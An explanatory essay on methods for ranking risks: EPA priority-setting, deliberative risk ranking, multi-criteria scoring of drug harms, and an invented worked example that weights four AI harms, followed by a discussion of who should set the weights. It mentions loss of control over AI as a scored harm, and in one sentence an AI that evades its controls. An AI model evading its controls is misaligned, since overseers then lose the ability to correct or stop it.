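In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its own managers and experts which environmental problems were the worst. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how they divided the field into 31 problems, such as indoor radon and abandoned waste sites, and split into four groups. One group ranked the problems by cancer risk, one by other health risks, one by damage to ecosystems, and one by "welfare" losses such as hazy air and corroded buildings. Nobody combined the four rankings, so the participants didn't have to decide how many cases of cancer were as bad as a given amount of damage to an ecosystem.

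EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) reported the results. No problem ranked high on all four lists, or low on all four. Indoor radon ranked high for health and low for ecosystems. Global warming ranked the other way round, though few health researchers today would rank its health risk low. The staff could still draw some conclusions without weighing health against ecosystems. Pesticide residues on food ranked high on three lists or at least medium on all four, while hazardous waste sites and other threats to groundwater never ranked above medium.

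The public ranked the risks differently from the EPA's experts. In national polls, chemical waste was among the top worries and global warming was near the bottom. The EPA's spending followed the polls more closely than it followed its experts' estimates.

Morgenstern doesn't conclude that the spending was wrong. The staff estimated the risk that remained under existing controls, so industrial water pollution may have looked minor only because the EPA was already working hard on it. They also ignored the cost of reducing each risk, whether people had accepted it voluntarily, and whether some people bore an unfair share of it. If the public cared about fairness, some of the gap between the polls and the experts' views may have come from different values rather than ignorance.

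Much of the ranking was also guesswork. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but they had to guess whether those were the worst or only a small part of the problem, because there were hundreds or thousands of others. They ended up confident in their rankings, but they all worked for the same agency, so their agreement is weak evidence that people with different values could agree.

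### Twenty-two dangers at an invented school

The White House's science office later wanted a more systematic method that would show the reasons behind people's priorities. Keith Florig, Kara Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed one and tested it on an invented school, Centerville Middle School, with 430 pupils and 22 risks, from lightning to food poisoning. They designed the method mainly for the general public.

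Fischhoff and Willis, in *Adolescent Vulnerability*, describe the procedure. Participants get a short brochure on each risk, in a standard format, with low, high and best estimates of features such as yearly deaths and the worst possible single accident. Each person first ranks the risks alone. They also say how much each feature matters to them, and the moderators calculate the ranking those weights imply. If the two rankings differ, the participant is encouraged to work out why. The group then discusses the risks and tries to agree, but nobody has to. At the end, everyone ranks the risks again in private, partly so that shy people can record a view they didn't want to defend aloud.

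*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested this with 218 professional risk managers. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even though they didn't always agree on which features mattered most. Participants agreed less about one set of risks the researchers call "high-variance".

It may seem odd that people can disagree about weights and agree on the ranking. Fischhoff and Willis give a calculation that helps to explain it. They scored five of the school's risks from 0 to 1 on twelve features, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results:

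Concern = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

They did this for four imaginary people with different weights. In the table, 1 means the greatest concern.

| Risk | Cares only about death | Also about serious injury and illness | Also about minor injury and illness | Also about control, uncertainty and similar features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common infections | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
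| Common infections | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Deliberate injury by others | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Lead poisoning | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Common infections move from second place to last, depending on the weights. But the less common infections are always first or second, and lead poisoning is always in the bottom two. The less common infections are at least as bad as the common ones on eleven of the twelve features and milder only on the number of minor, short illnesses, so only a very large weight on that feature would rank the common infections as worse.

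This is somewhat encouraging for ranking AI risks, but the brochures gave everyone the same facts, whereas people who argue about AI often have very different forecasts. Centerville's risks also don't raise the question of whether it is bad when good lives never begin. And because the school was invented, none of the risk managers stood to lose a job or a grant over the result.

### Which drug does the most harm?

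The British psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips went further and gave each danger a single score. In *Drug Harms in the UK* (2010), they describe a one-day workshop where a small group of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others, and then weighted the criteria. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

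Alcohol's lead came from harm to others, which contributed 46 of its 72 points, compared with 17 of crack's 54. The group had given harm to others 54% of the total weight and harm to users 46%. Crack would match alcohol only if the weight on harm to users rose to almost 70%, so alcohol's first place doesn't depend on the exact weights.

The ranking depends on what the group chose to measure. Alcohol harms so many bystanders partly because so many people drink, and a ranking of harm per user could look different. The drug policy researchers Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson objected in 2011 to basing drug laws on a single ranking of harmfulness. Drug specialists also set the weights, and their training gave them no special authority on how much a user's death matters compared with a neighbour's burgled house.

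### Four AI harms and three sets of weights

The same method works for AI. The scores in this example are all invented and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. Farah weights the three criteria equally. Goran gives near-term deaths a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each. Hana gives the burden on disadvantaged people 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

| Harm | Near-term deaths | Irreversibility | Burden on disadvantaged people | Farah's total | Goran's total | Hana's total |
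|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 60 | 100 | 20 | 60.0 | 60 | 44 |
| Weapons misuse | 80 | 60 | 30 | 56.7 | 66 | 46 |
| Discriminatory decisions | 10 | 10 | 90 | 36.7 | 26 | 58 |
| Fraud | 5 | 5 | 60 | 23.3 | 16 | 38 |

Each of them ranks a different harm first. But they all rank discrimination above fraud, as would anyone else who accepts these scores, because discrimination is worse on every criterion. This is called dominance, and it means people can rank that pair without discussing the weights.

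For the other pairs, a sensitivity test shows how far the weights can move before the order changes. Let w be the weight on disadvantaged people, and split the rest equally between the other two criteria:

Loss of control = 80 − 60w

Weapons misuse = 70 − 40w

Discriminatory decisions = 10 + 80w

All three scores equal 50 when w is one half. Loss of control ranks first when w is lower, and discrimination ranks first when it is higher. Two people who set w at 0.1 and 0.4 both rank loss of control first, so they don't need to agree on w to agree on first place. If they set it at 0.4 and 0.6, their disagreement about values changes which risk ranks first, and the test can't determine which weight is right.

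It also takes the scores for granted. If loss of control scored 50 for near-term deaths instead of 60, it would tie with weapons on Farah's weights. The 60 combines a forecast with several decisions about the scale, though whoever chose it may have thought of it as a factual estimate. If each point stands for the same number of deaths, weapons, at 80, kill eight times as many people as discrimination, at 10. If every ten points stand for ten times as many deaths, weapons kill ten million times as many.

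The ranking also depends on the top of the scale. Suppose the scale for deaths is proportional and a score of 100 stands for 10 million deaths. If an analyst raises the top to 20 million, every score for deaths is halved. Goran's totals for weapons and loss of control are then both 42, so weapons no longer rank above loss of control, although neither the facts nor his stated weights have changed. People therefore can't interpret a weight of 0.6 on "deaths" until they know how many deaths the scale covers.

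A dominance result is only as reliable as the list of criteria. If somebody adds "money lost" and fraud scores 80 on it while discrimination scores 20, discrimination no longer dominates fraud. Including irreversibility as a criterion could also count some harms twice, since every death is irreversible and already appears in the first column.

### Keeping only what everyone accepts

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the 1970s that people can make useful comparisons without a complete ranking. He gives the example of Nero, who supposedly enjoyed playing music while Rome burned. We may have no exact way to compare Nero's pleasure with other people's suffering, but we can still say that Romans were worse off overall, because any remotely reasonable comparison gives that result.

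A similar method builds a partial ranking from only the comparisons that hold under every set of weights someone reasonably defends. Farah, Goran and Hana all rank fraud below the other three harms. They agree on no other comparison, so their partial ranking places those three above fraud but doesn't rank them against each other.

They could force a complete ranking by voting on each pair. Weapons would beat loss of control by two votes to one, and both would beat discrimination. Averaging their totals gives the same order. But Hana still thinks discrimination is the worst of the four, and the vote gives her no reason to change her mind.

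A partial ranking can be enough to act on. The US Department of Homeland Security had to compare threats as different as terrorism, smuggled drugs and invasive species. According to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, it sought a consensus on which threats stood out from the rest. Officials can start work on that top group without knowing which threat comes first.

### Does discussion bring people closer?

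Farah, Goran and Hana might also disagree less after talking. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* tested the Carnegie Mellon approach with Chinese participants and found that agreement grew during the exercise. It also found that cultural differences from Americans had little effect on how well the method worked. Other trials suggest the effect of discussion can be small. In one set of tests, lay people's rankings hardly changed after a group discussion, and people who received detailed information about the hazards ranked them much like people who received none.

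Some evidence on AI comes from a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

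The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 didn't change it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers moved the most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs.

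So an evening's discussion can change how people see an AI risk, at least for a few minutes. The result is much weaker evidence that deliberation changes a ranking. The priority question mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only as other dangers that deserve attention, and someone could strongly agree with it while thinking that weapons are worse. There was no comparison group, one of the two people on stage was there to argue one side, and 40 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. People's probability estimates also rose, so we can't tell whether anybody's values changed.

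The two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely changed their views over eight weeks, but they were arguing about a probability. Nobody seems to have brought together people who rank AI harms differently and asked them to agree on how to weigh those harms.

The Delphi study's severity scale, which Saeri and colleagues wrote themselves, would be a good place to start. In a separate study, participants could try to agree on the scale before anyone rates a risk. They could debate in anonymous rounds, as the Delphi experts did, whether systematic voter suppression is worse than a hundred deaths. If their answers still varied widely, the researchers could publish the range and show which positions in the ranking depend on it. Settling the scale first would also make it harder for people to choose one that favours the risk they want ranked highest.

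### Agreeing on what to do

People who can't agree on a ranking may still agree on a policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think we owe it to nature, and others because a rare plant might contain a medicine. Both groups can support the same law without settling who is right.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argue that people worried about AI's immediate effects and people worried about its long-term effects can work together on selected projects while keeping their own views. They suggest, for example, protecting public debate from manipulation. One person might support that because propaganda hurts minorities today, and another because a society that can't agree on facts would handle a runaway AI badly.

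Roytburg and Miller point to similar overlaps in research. Ethics and safety researchers both need ways to look inside AI systems. Ethics researchers want transparency so that people can understand the decisions that affect them, while safety researchers study interpretability, or what goes on inside a model. But few people work across the two fields. About 5% of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection account for more than 85% of the connections between them, so cooperation could suffer if a handful of researchers moved on.

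Some policies would plausibly reduce several risks at once. Independent auditors with access to a model could test whether it makes biased decisions and whether it helps people build weapons. Legal protection for whistleblowers covers both an engineer who reports a faulty benefits system and one who reports that an AI has evaded its controls. If a measure reduces every harm on the list and has no drawbacks, dominance applies, so everyone should want it however they weight the harms.

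Real measures cost money, though, and each group may prefer to spend it on its own concern. Even so, groups can have good reason to cooperate when no shared project is anyone's first choice. In an invented example, three groups have $10 million each, and each cares about a different harm. A group could spend its money on a specialised project that removes 10 units of its own harm and does nothing for the others, or on shared audits that remove 4 units of each harm. A group acting alone should choose its own project. But if all three pay for audits, and the effects add up, each group gets 12 units of what it wants instead of 10. If each group's spending on audits removed only 3 units of each harm, the total would be 9, and the groups would do better apart.

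Cooperation is harder when reducing one risk makes another worse. A company that reads its users' messages to catch people designing pathogens also invades everyone else's privacy. Publishing a model's inner workings stops a few companies from controlling it, but criminals can then remove its safeguards. In these cases people do have to decide which harm matters more.

They also have to choose between projects that compete for the same money and have nothing in common. Legal help for people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, for example, won't make a laboratory any safer. Even then, they may not need to fund only the top risk. Morgenstern suspects that the first money spent on a problem usually does more good than later money, which is a reason to fund a serious but neglected risk before adding to a well-funded one. Fischhoff and Willis warn that such a comparison is useless, or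 worse, if nobody can move the money. Officials may then cancel a worthwhile programme because something else is a "better buy", without ever funding the alternative.

### Who should set the weights?

Experts are an obvious choice because they understand the harms, but that understanding doesn't settle how to weigh one harm against another. A biologist can know how a virus spreads without knowing how many thefts are as bad as a death. Stephen Breyer, a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed a small central group of experienced civil servants to make American risk regulation more consistent. Kunreuther and Slovic reply that technical analysis can't remove conflicts over values or make people trust the officials in charge. Experts also tend to resemble one another. The Delphi panel, for example, was mostly Western.

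Elected bodies have a better claim to decide for everyone, and voters can remove them. But they often avoid the decision. Morgenstern complains that the US Congress passed nine major laws that gave the EPA more goals than it could meet, without saying which to drop. Congress also held the EPA responsible for every goal it missed. If a parliament calls every AI risk a priority, whichever official draws up the budget ends up deciding how much weight each risk gets.

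The people who bear a risk also have a claim to a say in the decision. In the 1980s, local opposition led developers to cancel or postpone 28 of the 34 rubbish incinerators proposed for California. Some states tried to take such decisions away from local governments, but this often backfired. Kunreuther and Slovic prefer a process in which residents investigate the plans, negotiate the terms and can refuse the plant. They report some evidence that this approach has helped to get plants built.

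A similar process could work for an AI system that decides benefit claims in one city, because claimants could join the panel that sets its standards. It couldn't work for the risk of extinction, because everyone alive is exposed to it, and if each of eight billion people had a veto, someone would block any decision, including one to slow AI down. Future generations can't take part, and people in other countries have no vote on the laws that govern American AI companies.

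It is probably best to divide the work. Specialists would estimate the harms and publish the assumptions behind each score. Panels of ordinary people, with extra places for those most exposed to the harms, would discuss the weights and report where they still disagree. An elected body would then choose the weights and publish the rankings that both the adopted and the rejected weights produce. Fischhoff and Willis caution that any procedure favours people who are fluent in it, so the panels would need independent help with the numbers. Hana might still lose the vote, but she could see that discrimination missed first place because of a weight rather than a forecast, and she could campaign to change that weight at the next election.
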